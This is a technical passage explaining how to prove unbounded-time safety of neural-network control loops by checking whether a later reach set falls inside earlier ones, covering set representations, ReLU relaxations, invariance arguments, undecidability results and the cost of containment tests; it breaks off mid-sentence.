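# Proving unbounded-time safety of neural control loops by testing whether a reach set falls inside an earlier one

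## Neural control loops, reach sets and how sets are stored

A neural control loop is a physical system, the plant, whose control input a neural network computes from the system's state. Researchers have built adaptive cruise controllers, emergency brakes and collision-avoidance units for drones this way. Nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in every state, so engineers who want a guarantee use reachability analysis rather than simulating one trajectory at a time. A program computes sets that contain every state the loop can be in after one step, after two steps, and so on, and checks that none of them contains an unsafe state. The analysis ends after finitely many steps, but the loop may run indefinitely. One way to extend the guarantee to unbounded time is to continue until a later set falls inside an earlier one. Whether that ever happens, and whether it can be checked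 with an acceptable amount of computation, depends heavily on how the program computes and stores its sets.

### The loop

Most neural control loops run on a clock. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, describe the plant by a differential equation and let the network read the state only at fixed sampling times. Between two samples the control value stays constant, an arrangement known as a zero-order hold. Following the plant over one sampling period then gives a map from the state x at one sampling time to the state x⁺ at the next:

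x⁺ = f(x, N(x), w), with w in W.

N is the network, usually a feedforward ReLU network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry of the result. The disturbance w stands for wind, friction, sensor noise and anything else the model does not specify. The engineer knows only that w stays in a bounded set W.

A safety question adds an initial set, which holds all the states in which the loop may start, and an unsafe set. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance controller for unmanned aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) starts the loop when another aircraft comes within 8,000 feet and defines the unsafe set as everything closer than 500 feet. The controller consists of 45 small networks, one of which runs each second and selects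 one of five turn rates. Because the controller needs time to compute, the paper's model applies each command one period late and includes the command currently in force in the state. Other proofs should also include such variables, because the next state has to depend only on the current state and the disturbance. Omitting one, such as a delayed command or a filter's memory, invalidates every argument built on the map f.

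### Successors, enclosures and reach sets

The successor of a set S is the set of all states reachable from S in one control step, over all allowed disturbances:

Post(S) = { f(x, N(x), w) : x in S, w in W }.

For most loops no program can compute this set exactly, so tools compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the true one. The reach sets R_0, R_1, R_2, ... are enclosures computed in sequence. R_0 contains the initial set and each R_{k+1} contains Post(R_k), so by induction R_k contains every state possible after k steps. If R_k does not overlap the unsafe set, the loop is safe at step k. If they do overlap, the loop may still be safe at that step, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the enclosure added. The enclosing methods in the verification tool NNV (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore return only "safe" or "unknown", and the tool falls back on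 simulation to look for a real violation.

With a continuous-time plant, the sets R_k describe the states only at sampling times, so a trajectory can pass through the unsafe set undetected between two samples. Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for this reason. A sound tool also encloses the states reached within each sampling period and checks those enclosures against the unsafe set.

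Even if R_0 to R_k all miss the unsafe set, the loop may still reach it at step k+1. For example, the loop x⁺ = x + 0.1 starts anywhere in [0, 0.1] and is unsafe when x ≥ 1. Its reach sets are [0.1, 0.2], [0.2, 0.3] and so on, all of them exact. After eight steps the state lies in [0.8, 0.9] and every set so far is safe, but the ninth set is [0.9, 1.0], which touches the unsafe set. Tighter enclosures would not have helped because the sets are already exact, and a longer run would still check only finitely many steps.

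Most published guarantees have such a horizon. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, guarantee the safety of an emergency brake up to a chosen step k_max. The NNV cruise-control study covers 5 seconds, or 50 steps, after the car in front brakes. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) gives its guarantee for steps 1 to K. The 20-second limit for ACAS Xu has some justification, since the encounter ends once the other aircraft leaves sensor range, which is estimated to take 20 seconds. A cruise controller has no such natural end, so its proof needs a containment test, a procedure that decides whether, or soundly confirms that, one set lies inside another.

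### Six ways to store a set

A program must store sets in some form before it can compare them. The forms below differ in which operations require little computation, and a single hexagon in the plane can illustrate them all.

An H-polytope is a bounded set stored as a list of linear inequalities, Hx ≤ h. The hexagon needs six, which keep x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each between −2 and 2.

A V-polytope is the convex hull of listed points. The same hexagon has the corners (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, −2), (−2, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). The two lists are equally long in the plane, but their lengths can differ greatly in higher dimensions. In *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019) give the standard example of a box in n dimensions, which has 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners. Storing a 20-dimensional box takes 40 inequalities or more than a million points. Converting between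 the two forms can take exponential time, and they consider it often impractical beyond two or three dimensions.

A zonotope is the set of points reached by adding to a centre c any combination of given vectors, called generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1. The hexagon is centred at the origin and has generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Setting all three coefficients to 1 gives the corner (2, 2). Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, which limits the shapes it can take.

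An AH-polytope is the image of an H-polytope P under an affine map, that is, the set of points x̄ + Xp with p in P. Our hexagon is the image of the cube [−1, 1]³ under the map that sends (p₁, p₂, p₃) to (p₁ + p₃, p₂ + p₃). The cube is easy to describe with inequalities, and we don't have to work out the inequalities for the hexagon.

Star sets are the form most associated with neural networks. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define a star by a centre c, basis vectors v₁, ..., v_m and a predicate on the coefficients. The star contains every point c + α₁v₁ + ... + α_m v_m whose coefficients satisfy the predicate. They restrict the predicate to linear constraints Cα ≤ d. With the basis vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the star is then

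{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d },

which is the definition of an AH-polytope with c for x̄, V for X and { α : Cα ≤ d } for P, provided that the constraints bound the coefficients. There is nothing to convert, and any theorem about containment of AH-polytopes applies to such stars unchanged. The same goes for constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes with added linear equations between the coefficients.

Constraints let a star represent sets that a zonotope cannot. For example, cutting the hexagon with the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 adds the constraint α₁ + α₂ + 2α₃ ≤ 2 to the star as one new row in C and changes nothing else. The result is a pentagon with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0), (−2, −2) and (0, −2), which is not a zonotope because it is not centrally symmetric.

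The support function describes a set by its extent in each direction d, measured as the largest value of d·x over the set. For a zonotope with center c, this is d·c plus the sum of |d·g| over the generators g. For the hexagon it is |d₁| + |d₂| + |d₁ + d₂|, which equals 4 in direction (1, 1). Each value gives one inequality that every point in the set satisfies. The inequalities for the four axis directions enclose the hexagon in the square [−2, 2]², and adding those for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) recovers it exactly.

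| Form | Affine map | Adding another set | Cutting with a half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-polytope | easy if the map is invertible, otherwise a costly projection | costly | append one inequality |
| V-polytope | map each point | form all pairwise sums | compute new corners |
| Zonotope | map centre and generators | join the generator lists | usually no longer a zonotope |
| AH-polytope, star | map centre and basis vectors | join both lists and both constraint systems | append one constraint |
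| Support function | map the direction with the transposed matrix | add the two values | no simple formula |

"Adding" two sets means taking their Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. A control step consists almost entirely of the three operations in the table: affine maps for the network's layers and a linear plant, a sum for the disturbance, and cuts wherever a ReLU's input changes sign. This is why zonotopes and stars dominate the field. When Tran and colleagues ran an older polyhedron method on the ACAS Xu networks, it timed out on most of them.

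### Computing one step

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) identifies tightly enclosing the network's output as the hardest step, and the ReLUs cause the difficulty. For each neuron, the tool computes bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on the input z over the current set. It uses the support formula if the set is a zonotope and solves two small optimisation problems if it is a star. If l ≥ 0, the neuron returns its input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. Both cases are affine, so the tool handles them exactly. The difficult case is l < 0 < u, where the bounds don't determine the sign of z.

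An exact method splits the set at z = 0 and continues with both halves. In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) compute a layer's output this way as a union of polytopes, with up to 2ⁿ sign patterns for n neurons. The next control step starts from all the pieces, and their number can multiply again.

The usual alternative keeps one set and replaces the ReLU by linear bounds on its output y. The tightest convex choice for a single neuron is a triangle:

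y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A star takes these in directly. It gains one new coefficient, which stands for y, and three constraints, as Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) set out in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*. A zonotope cannot hold a triangle, so it uses a parallelogram around it:

y = λz + μ + με, with λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and ε between −1 and 1.

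The new coefficient ε adds one generator. For z in [−1, 1], this gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, matching the worked example in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). The parallelogram always has twice the area of the triangle.

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with a small network. It has two inputs in [0, 1] and two hidden neurons with inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, whose outputs are added. The first neuron's input is never negative, while the second's ranges over [−1, 1], so the second neuron is undecided. The true output range is [0, 2], and the parallelogram with μ = 0.25 gives [0, 2.5]. Their printed calculation uses 0.5 instead of 0.25 and gets [0, 3], which is sound but looser than necessary. The triangle also gives [0, 2.5], so the extra constraints of a star do not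 tighten the bounds in every direction.

Tran and colleagues tried to prove one safety property on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Zonotopes succeeded on 2 networks and took 3 seconds in total. Stars with the triangle relaxation succeeded on 29 and took 52 seconds. The exact star method settled all 45 and took 1,371 seconds. These results are for single passes through a network. In a control loop, the output of one pass feeds the next, so over-approximation error can build up.

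What remains is to combine the control set with the plant, and here a careless implementation can lose more than the ReLUs did. Suppose that x lies in [0, 1], the plant is x⁺ = x + u, and the network computes u = −ReLU(x). Every trajectory lands on 0. A tool that remembers only "x is in [0, 1]" and "u is in [−1, 0]" adds the two intervals and reports [−1, 1]. The remedy is to express state and control through the same coefficients. For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, Tran and colleagues carry the state as c + Vα and the control as c′ + V′α, with one shared list α and one shared set of constraints. The next state is then

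(Ac + Bc′) + (AV + BV′)α,

and the cancellation survives. Zonotopes can do the same if the tool keeps track of which generator is which. The disturbance comes last, as a Minkowski sum that appends its own generators.

So the description grows at every step. If 30 ReLUs stay undecided and the disturbance has two independent components, a zonotope gains 32 generators per step, or 320 over ten steps. A star gains 32 coefficients and 94 constraints per step. Zonotope tools limit this growth by order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators.

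### Three terms from complexity theory

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. Solvers routinely handle thousands of variables, and solving time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Evaluating the support function of a star is a linear program.

In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables must also take whole-number values, typically 0 or 1. Solvers branch on these values, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of integer variables. An undecided ReLU can be encoded exactly using a variable δ that is 0 or 1 and the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ). The output y is 0 when δ = 0 and equals z when δ = 1. Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem back into a linear program, and the constraints on y and z become the triangle again.

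A problem is coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Deciding whether one polytope contains another can be coNP-hard. A single point of the inner polytope that lies outside the outer one is a short proof of a "no", but a "yes" may have no short proof. coNP-hardness describes the worst case, so particular instances can still be easy.

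### The running example

One loop is small enough to follow by hand. It has a single state variable, and its network has two hidden neurons:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with u = −0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.8 ReLU(−x) and |w| ≤ 0.1.

Without control, the state would grow by a fifth at every step. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the network computes u = −0.8x, and the exact loop is x⁺ = 0.4x + w. On any interval with zero in its interior, each neuron is active for some states and inactive for others.

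## State what must lie inside what

Let the running example, x⁺ = 0.4x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, start anywhere in R_0 = [−1, 1]. After one step the state is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 away from zero, so R_1 = [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside R_0. Every state possible after one step is therefore also a possible starting state, so the next step ends in [−0.5, 0.5] again, as does every later step. If the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1.5, one step of reachability analysis and one comparison of two intervals are enough to prove that the loop is safe forever.

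A run closes when a later reach set lies inside an earlier one, or inside the union of earlier ones. The running example closes after one step. Most loops take longer, and for those, the choice of sets to compare matters a lot.

### The invariance proof

A set is invariant if its successor lies inside it, so that no trajectory leaves it. Suppose that R_0 contains the initial set, that R_{i+1} contains Post(R_i) for every i from 0 to k − 1, and that R_k lies inside the union

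U = R_0 ∪ R_1 ∪ ... ∪ R_{k−1}.

Then U is invariant. Take any state in U. It lies in some R_i with i < k, so the next state lies in Post(R_i) and hence in R_{i+1}. If i + 1 < k, then R_{i+1} is one of the sets that make up U. If i + 1 = k, then R_{i+1} is R_k, which lies inside U by assumption. In one line:

Post(U) = Post(R_0) ∪ ... ∪ Post(R_{k−1}) ⊆ R_1 ∪ ... ∪ R_k ⊆ U.

Every trajectory starts in R_0, which is part of U, so it never leaves U. If U contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe at every sampling time.

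In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) use this condition in what they describe as the first method for verifying the time-unbounded safety of neural networks that control dynamical systems. Their program computes a sequence of reach sets. After each one, it checks whether the newest set lies in the union of the earlier ones and whether any set so far touches the unsafe states.

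The tool only has to guarantee that R_{i+1} contains Post(R_i), and many existing tools do. One example is auto-LiRPA, the bounding library behind the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). It bounds every coordinate of the next state over a box or polytope of current states, and repeating this gives a suitable sequence. The tutorial mentions using the sequence to verify safety over a finite horizon. Extending this to unbounded time would only require adding a containment test after each step.

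In particular, the tool need not be monotone, that is, it need not give a smaller enclosure whenever the input set is smaller. Exact successors are monotone, but common enclosures are not. For example, suppose the tool bounds ReLU(z) − 0.5z with the parallelogram relaxation. For z in [−1, 1], the result is [0, 0.5], which is exact. For the smaller set [−0.1, 1], the slope of the parallelogram rises from 0.5 to 0.91 and the result is about [−0.04, 0.5], which is not contained in the first. The proof still holds because it applies the exact successor to U and uses each computed enclosure only once, for the set from which the tool computed it. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*. Once one of their computed sets lies inside its predecessor, exact iterations can't leave it, although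 further computed enclosures can.

So the analyst should stop when the run closes. If the tool keeps going, later sets may extend outside U again, but the proof still holds. Feeding U back into the tool is not a useful check, because the tool may return a set larger than U even though U is invariant.

### Which earlier set to test against

The union is the most permissive outer set, but there are simpler choices.

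| Outer set for R_k | What success proves | Tests at step k |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set R_0 | the state is back in R_0 after every k steps | 1 |
| Previous set R_{k−1} | R_{k−1} is invariant by itself | 1 |
| Any single earlier set R_j | from step j on, the state cycles through R_j, ..., R_{k−1} | up to k |
| Union of R_0 to R_{k−1} | the union is invariant | 1, but usually a much harder one |

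All of R_0 to R_{k−1} must avoid the unsafe set, whichever outer set contains R_k, because the loop passes through them before reaching R_k.

If a loop settles away from its initial set, each reach set should be tested against the previous one. For example, suppose the controller cancels the state completely, so that x⁺ = w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and the loop starts in [2, 3]. Then R_1 and R_2 both equal [−0.1, 0.1], so R_2 lies inside R_1, but no later set lies inside R_0. Other loops need a comparison with an older set. If the loop x⁺ = −x starts in [0, 1], its sets alternate between [0, 1] and [−1, 0], so R_2 lies inside R_0 but no set lies inside the one just before it. Testing each set against every earlier set individually catches both cases, but over 50 steps it takes up to 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 tests instead of 50.

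Some runs close only against the union. Take x⁺ = 2.5 − 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.5, started in [0, 2]. The exact sets are

R_0 = [0, 2], R_1 = [1, 3], R_2 = [0.5, 2.5].

R_2 lies inside R_0 ∪ R_1 = [0, 3], so the run closes after two steps. R_2 does not lie inside R_0 or R_1 alone, and no later set lies inside a single earlier one, because all the sets are distinct intervals of length 2.

In return, containment in a single set gives timing information that an invariant union does not. If R_k lies inside R_j, the state is in R_j at step j, at step k, and again after every further k − j steps.

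Program analysts often avoid the union by merging sets at each step. They compute a single set J_{i+1} that contains both J_i and Post(J_i), and stop when J_{i+1} lies inside J_i. Goubault and Putot (2009) iterate this way with zonotopes in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*. Each test then has a single outer set, but the merged set also includes states between J_i and Post(J_i) that belong to neither.

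Müller and colleagues advise against merging when analysing networks that apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. In a small two-dimensional example, the merged set was too loose to confirm the classification, while the sequence without merging confirmed it. Part of their objection doesn't apply to control loops. They need only the final values, so including intermediate states makes the merged set unnecessarily loose. A safety proof has to cover the intermediate states anyway, so the only unnecessary states are those added to fill in the merged set.

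When the tool stores R_k as a list of pieces, as Bacci and colleagues' program does, the analyst can test each piece separately. A piece needs no successor if it lies inside sets whose successors the tool has already computed. The run closes when no pieces remain. One mistake is to discard two identical pieces, each because the other contains it, which leaves both without a computed successor. Clavière and colleagues similarly stop following a piece in their ACAS Xu analysis once the encounter is over for every state in it. Their analysis proves safety up to that point.

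### What the analyst may enlarge

The outer set must be the exact set that the tool propagated, not a looser enclosure of it. Otherwise R_k may contain states that only the enclosure includes, and the tool has not computed where the loop goes from those states.

A tool can wrongly report safety if it tests containment in an enlarged copy of an earlier reach set. Suppose the loop x⁺ = 1.5x starts in R_0 = [−1, 1] and |x| ≥ 3 is unsafe. The exact successor is R_1 = [−1.5, 1.5]. If the tool keeps a rounded copy [−2, 2] of R_0 for comparisons, R_1 lies inside the copy and neither set touches the unsafe states, so the tool may report safety for all time. However, the state can reach 3.375 at step 3. The same error occurs when a tool checks only that the bounding box of R_k lies inside the bounding box of R_j, or when it simplifies R_j after propagating it and tests against the simplified version.

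A less obvious variant arises when a tool bounds the state after i steps directly from R_0, treating i copies of the loop as one long computation. Each R_i then contains every state reachable at step i, which is enough for a finite-horizon proof. But R_{i+1} need not contain Post(R_i), so the invariance proof fails. In the loop above, a loose first bound might give R_1 = [−4, 4] and a tight second one R_2 = [−2.25, 2.25]. R_2 lies inside R_1, although the loop diverges. With sets computed this way, R_0 is the only safe choice of outer set. If R_k lies inside R_0, the same k enclosures apply again to the next k steps.

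The analyst may replace the inner set R_k with any set Q that contains it, because if Q lies inside the outer set, so does R_k. The only risk is that Q fails the containment test when R_k would have passed. Shrinking the outer set is sound for the same reason. The analyst may also continue the run from Q, which then counts as the propagated set and can serve as an outer set later.

Müller and colleagues enlarge both the outer and inner sets. Their containment test works only if the outer zonotope has a special form, so they regularly replace the current set with a larger one of that form. The replacement is a legitimate outer set because they continue the computation from it. They enlarge the inner set only for the comparison.

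### Which coordinates to compare

The state has to include everything that affects the system's future, apart from the disturbance, and a containment test has to compare all of it. A vehicle whose position is again between 0 and 1 metre, but which now moves twice as fast, has not returned to an earlier state.

The variables people leave out of the state tend to be the controller's, rather than physical ones such as velocity. In ACAS Xu, the state includes the current turn command, so each set that Clavière and colleagues compute pairs a box of plant states with one command. A containment test should compare only boxes with the same command, because the command also selects the network that computes the next one, and identical boxes with different commands evolve differently. The state should likewise include any controller memory, such as the hidden state of a recurrent network, and any reference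 signal the controller has to track.

Disturbances need a similar check. The set W allows a new, independent value at every step. If the model limits how fast the wind can change, the current wind speed must be a state coordinate. The analyst can also drop the limit and let the wind jump, which is sound but gives larger reach sets. Similarly, a constant the engineer doesn't know exactly, such as the vehicle's mass, can be a state coordinate or be allowed to vary at every step.

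When the safety requirement changes with time, the state must include the step number. If every step can have a different unsafe set, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) allows up to a fixed horizon, the step number never returns to an earlier value, so no reach set can fall inside an earlier one. If the requirement repeats every p steps, storing the step number modulo p is enough, and the outer set for R_k is the union of the earlier R_j for which k − j is a multiple of p. A controller that runs its network only at every fourth sampling time needs the same treatment, with p = 4.

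The analyst may leave out a coordinate that affects neither the other coordinates nor the unsafe set, and sometimes has to. In the cruise-control model of Bacci and colleagues, the car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Its absolute position grows forever, so reach sets that include it never fall inside earlier ones. Octagons, which bound sums and differences of coordinates, kept the distance between the cars positive but produced an endless sequence of sets along the road. When the description kept the distance but dropped the absolute position, a later set fell inside an earlier one and all the sets were safe. The position can be dropped here because the network takes only the distance and the car's own speed as inputs, and a crash means that the distance has fallen to zero.

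In zonotope tools, generators often trace back to the initial state, so a zonotope can record how the current state depends on the initial one. Plain containment ignores this dependence. Goubault and Putot give an example in which one zonotope lies strictly inside another yet gives worse bounds on the difference between a function's output and its input, [−3, 3] instead of [−1, 1], because it no longer shares a generator with the input. Their analysis depends on such relations, so they order zonotopes by a stricter criterion than containment. A proof about the current state alone doesn't need the stricter criterion. If the requirement mentions the starting state, for example "never more than five metres from the take-off point", the take-off point has to become a coordinate of the state.

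### Between sampling times

With a continuous-time plant, containment at the sampling times and safety between them need separate checks. For each R_i, let F_i enclose all states the plant passes through during one sampling period that starts in R_i. A single box for a whole period contains many unreachable states, so Clavière and colleagues split the period into shorter stretches and use one box for each.

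Suppose R_k lies inside the union of R_0 to R_{k−1}. Every later period then starts in one of these sets, say R_i, and the plant stays inside F_i until the next sample. The loop is therefore safe at all times if F_0 to F_{k−1} avoid the unsafe set, even if no F_i lies inside another.

With a sampled controller, F_j cannot serve as the outer set, even though it is larger than R_j and the plant does pass through it. Suppose the plant is an integrator, dx/dt = u, with a sampling period of one second, and the network computes N(0) = 1, N(1) = −0.5 and N(0.5) = 10. Starting from 0, the state is at 1 after one second and at 0.5 after two. It moves through the whole interval [0, 1] during the first second, so R_2 = {0.5} lies inside F_0. But when the state first passed 0.5, the controller was holding the command 1 and did not sample. At two seconds it samples the state at 0.5 and commands 10, so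 the state is 10.5 one second later.

The missing coordinate is the time left until the next sample. At a sampling time, a full period is left. The only states in F_j with a full period left are those in R_j, so a correct comparison reduces to testing whether R_k lies inside R_j.

A time-interval enclosure can serve as the outer set if the feedback acts continuously and neither the controller nor the plant depends on a clock. The rule about propagated sets still applies. If the tool computed F_j from R_j only to check safety, F_j may contain states whose later trajectories it has not enclosed. The tool has to propagate the intervals themselves, so that F_{j+1} contains every state the plant can reach from F_j one period later. The same invariance proof then applies to the sequence F_0, F_1, ... and covers all times.

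Using F_k as the inner set is always sound, whether or not the controller samples. F_k contains R_k, so this is another way of enlarging the inner set.

### What a failed test means

If the test does not show that R_k lies inside the outer set, the result is inconclusive. The loop may be unsafe, a later set may still complete the proof, the enclosures may be too loose, or the test may have missed a containment that holds. A state of R_k outside the outer set does not by itself show that the loop is unsafe, because the state may be safe or, if R_k is not exact, unreachable. Even with exact sets, a safe loop can fail every test. For example, the loop x⁺ = x + 1, started at 0 and unsafe below 0, is safe, but its state never returns to an earlier value.

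A run that passes the containment test also does not settle whether the system is safe if U overlaps the unsafe set. Bacci and colleagues' procedure stops with an inconclusive answer as soon as a computed set touches the unsafe states, and they say that it may otherwise run forever.

### Why no test can settle every loop

Better enclosures and a cleverer choice of outer set cannot settle every loop. Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable for nonlinear plants whatever the controller, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) show that it is also undecidable whether a loop with a ReLU network ever reaches a given target set, even when there is no disturbance and the plant merely copies the network's output into the state, so that x⁺ = N(x). This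 remains true even if the network has integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers whose width is not fixed, the loop starts in a single known state, and the target set is given by one output having a fixed value.

The proof makes the loop simulate a two-counter machine, which is a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line except the last adds one to a counter, subtracts one (leaving zero unchanged), or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the program. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it ever stops.

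Schilling and Zimmermann store the line number and the two counters as the three state variables and give every line its own small subnetwork. For whole numbers, a few ReLUs can check whether the program is at line ℓ. For example,

ReLU(ReLU(z − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(z − ℓ))

equals 1 at z = ℓ and 0 at every other whole number. All subnetworks run in parallel. The one for the current line carries out its instruction, the others pass the three numbers through, and the last layer subtracts the surplus copies. One control step is then one step of the program, and the loop reaches the target set exactly if the program stops. Longer programs need wider layers but no additional ones. A single hidden layer is also enough, provided that the number of inputs and outputs may grow with the program.

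The construction needs exact arithmetic and counters of unlimited size, which no physical controller has. Bounding the values would not by itself make the problem decidable. For this, Schilling and Zimmermann cite an older result by Siegelmann and Sontag on networks whose activation function levels off at 1, which keeps every neuron's output between 0 and 1.

Every sound containment test therefore fails to prove some safe loops safe. If a test eventually confirmed every safe loop and never confirmed an unsafe one, we could run it alongside a simulation from the single starting state. If the loop were unsafe, the simulation would eventually reach the target, and if it were safe, the test would confirm it. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide an undecidable question. For the same reason, no formula can compute from the network a number of steps such that, if a run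 hasn't closed by then, it never will and the loop is unsafe.

Finding violations is easier in this respect. Schilling and Zimmermann give a search that eventually finds every reachable target state, even from a whole polyhedron of starting states. It works for a class of plants that includes those switching between finitely many linear modes, but it runs forever if the loop is safe.

A loop may still be provably safe when its run fails to close. In one example program, line 0 adds one to the first counter, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if the second counter is zero, and line 2 stops. The second counter is always zero, so the program never reaches line 2 and the loop is safe. Its exact reach sets are single points, and none of them repeats because the first counter keeps growing. But the program never tests the first counter. If the analyst drops it, as Bacci and colleagues dropped the position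 on the road, the run closes after two steps.

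## Choose set representations by what the containment test costs

The time an exact containment test takes depends mainly on how the program stores the outer set. If the program stores it as a list of inequalities, the test is fast even when the inner set has hundreds of generators. If the program stores it as a zonotope or a star, no known exact algorithm is fast in every case, and very probably none exists.

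In the table below, LP stands for linear program. A problem is coNP-complete if it is coNP-hard and its "no" answers have short proofs, as they do for every pair listed.

| Inner set | Outer H-polytope | Outer V-polytope | Outer zonotope | Outer AH-polytope or star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-polytope | one LP per inequality | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| V-polytope | every inequality at every vertex | one LP per vertex | one LP per vertex | one LP per vertex |
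| Zonotope | one sum per inequality | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| AH-polytope or star | one LP per inequality | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

An exact containment test is practical if the program has the inequalities of the outer set or the vertices of the inner one. Tools for neural control loops usually have neither, because they propagate zonotopes or stars.

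### Outer sets with known inequalities

Let the outer set be {y : Hy ≤ h}, where H has q rows H_1, ..., H_q. An inner set S lies inside it exactly when, for every i, the support function of S in direction H_i is at most h_i. The exact test therefore computes q support-function values and compares each with its h_i. If a comparison fails, the point of S that attains the value lies outside the outer set.

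For an inner zonotope with centre c and generators g_1, ..., g_m, the support formula from the first section turns each comparison into a sum:

H_i·c + |H_i·g_1| + ... + |H_i·g_m| ≤ h_i.

For example, suppose the outer set is the hexagon from the first section and the inner set is a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). The sums are 1.5 in directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 in direction (1, −1). In the opposite directions they are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. All six are below the limit of 2, so the zonotope lies inside the hexagon. Larger cases still need little computation. Testing a zonotope with 320 generators against a six-dimensional box takes about 23,000 multiplications.

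For an inner star { c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }, each support-function value is the optimum of a linear program, which maximises H_i·(c + Vα) subject to Cα ≤ d. Sadraddini and Tedrake also give an equivalent condition without any maximisation. The star lies inside the H-polytope exactly when a matrix Λ with no negative entries satisfies

ΛC = HV and Λd ≤ h − Hc.

Each row of Λ combines the star's constraints into one inequality of the outer set. Searching for all of Λ at once is often slower than solving the q separate programs, but it lets a designer leave the inner set partly undetermined, for instance while choosing a controller. Given Λ, a reviewer can check both conditions by multiplying matrices in exact arithmetic, without trusting the rounding of the solver that found it.

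The initial set R_0 is usually a box, so testing whether a later set lies inside it takes little computation, whatever form the later set has. A star { ȳ + Yq : Hq ≤ h } is equally convenient as the outer set if it has exactly n linearly independent basis vectors in n dimensions, because Y is then invertible and the inequalities are HY⁻¹(y − ȳ) ≤ h. If a ReLU or a disturbance adds another basis vector, Y is no longer invertible and this conversion fails. The analyst can restore the convenient form during a run by replacing the current set with an enclosing box or parallelotope, but this makes the set looser. Tools based on template polyhedra fix the directions of the inequalities in advance and keep every reach set in inequality form.

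### Inner sets with known vertices

If a convex set contains all the vertices of a polytope, it contains the whole polytope, so an inner V-polytope needs one membership test per vertex. Each test is a linear program. A vertex is in an outer star if some coefficients satisfy the star's constraints and produce the vertex. It is in an outer V-polytope if it is a combination of that polytope's vertices with non-negative weights that add up to one.

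Membership in a zonotope has a formulation that also matters for the hard cases. Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, define the zonotope norm of a point p, for a zonotope Z centred at the origin with generator matrix G, as

‖p‖_Z = the smallest possible value of max |γ_i| over all γ with Gγ = p.

The point lies in Z exactly when its norm is at most 1. For the hexagon and the point (1.5, 0.5), the coefficients must satisfy γ₁ + γ₃ = 1.5 and γ₂ + γ₃ = 0.5. The best choice is γ = (0.75, −0.25, 0.75), so the norm is 0.75, and shrinking the hexagon to three quarters of its size would still leave the point inside it.

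Few reach sets have a short list of vertices. Checking the vertices of an inner zonotope with m generators can require trying all 2^m ways of setting its coefficients to 1 or −1.

### Where the other cases become hard

Freund and Orlin, whose results Sadraddini and Tedrake summarise, proved that deciding whether an H-polytope lies inside a V-polytope is coNP-complete. Here the inner set is described by its faces and the outer one by its corners. To use either of the efficient tests, the program must first convert one of the sets, which can make its description exponentially longer.

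Containment is hard to test for stars too. A V-polytope with corners v₁, ..., v_k is the star of all points α₁v₁ + ... + α_k v_k whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to one. An H-polytope is also a star, so a fast exact test for whether one star contains another would solve Freund and Orlin's problem. The same applies to constrained zonotopes. Sadraddini and Tedrake call the problem NP-complete, citing Kellner's proof for projections of H-polytopes, though strictly the NP-complete question is whether containment fails.

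The algebra shows what goes wrong. An inner set S lies outside the star { ȳ + Yq : Hq ≤ h } at some point exactly when S extends further than the star in some direction u. By linear-programming duality, the star's extent in direction u is the smallest value of u·ȳ + λ·h over all λ ≥ 0 with λH = uᵀY. Refuting containment therefore means finding a point x in S, a direction u and multipliers λ such that

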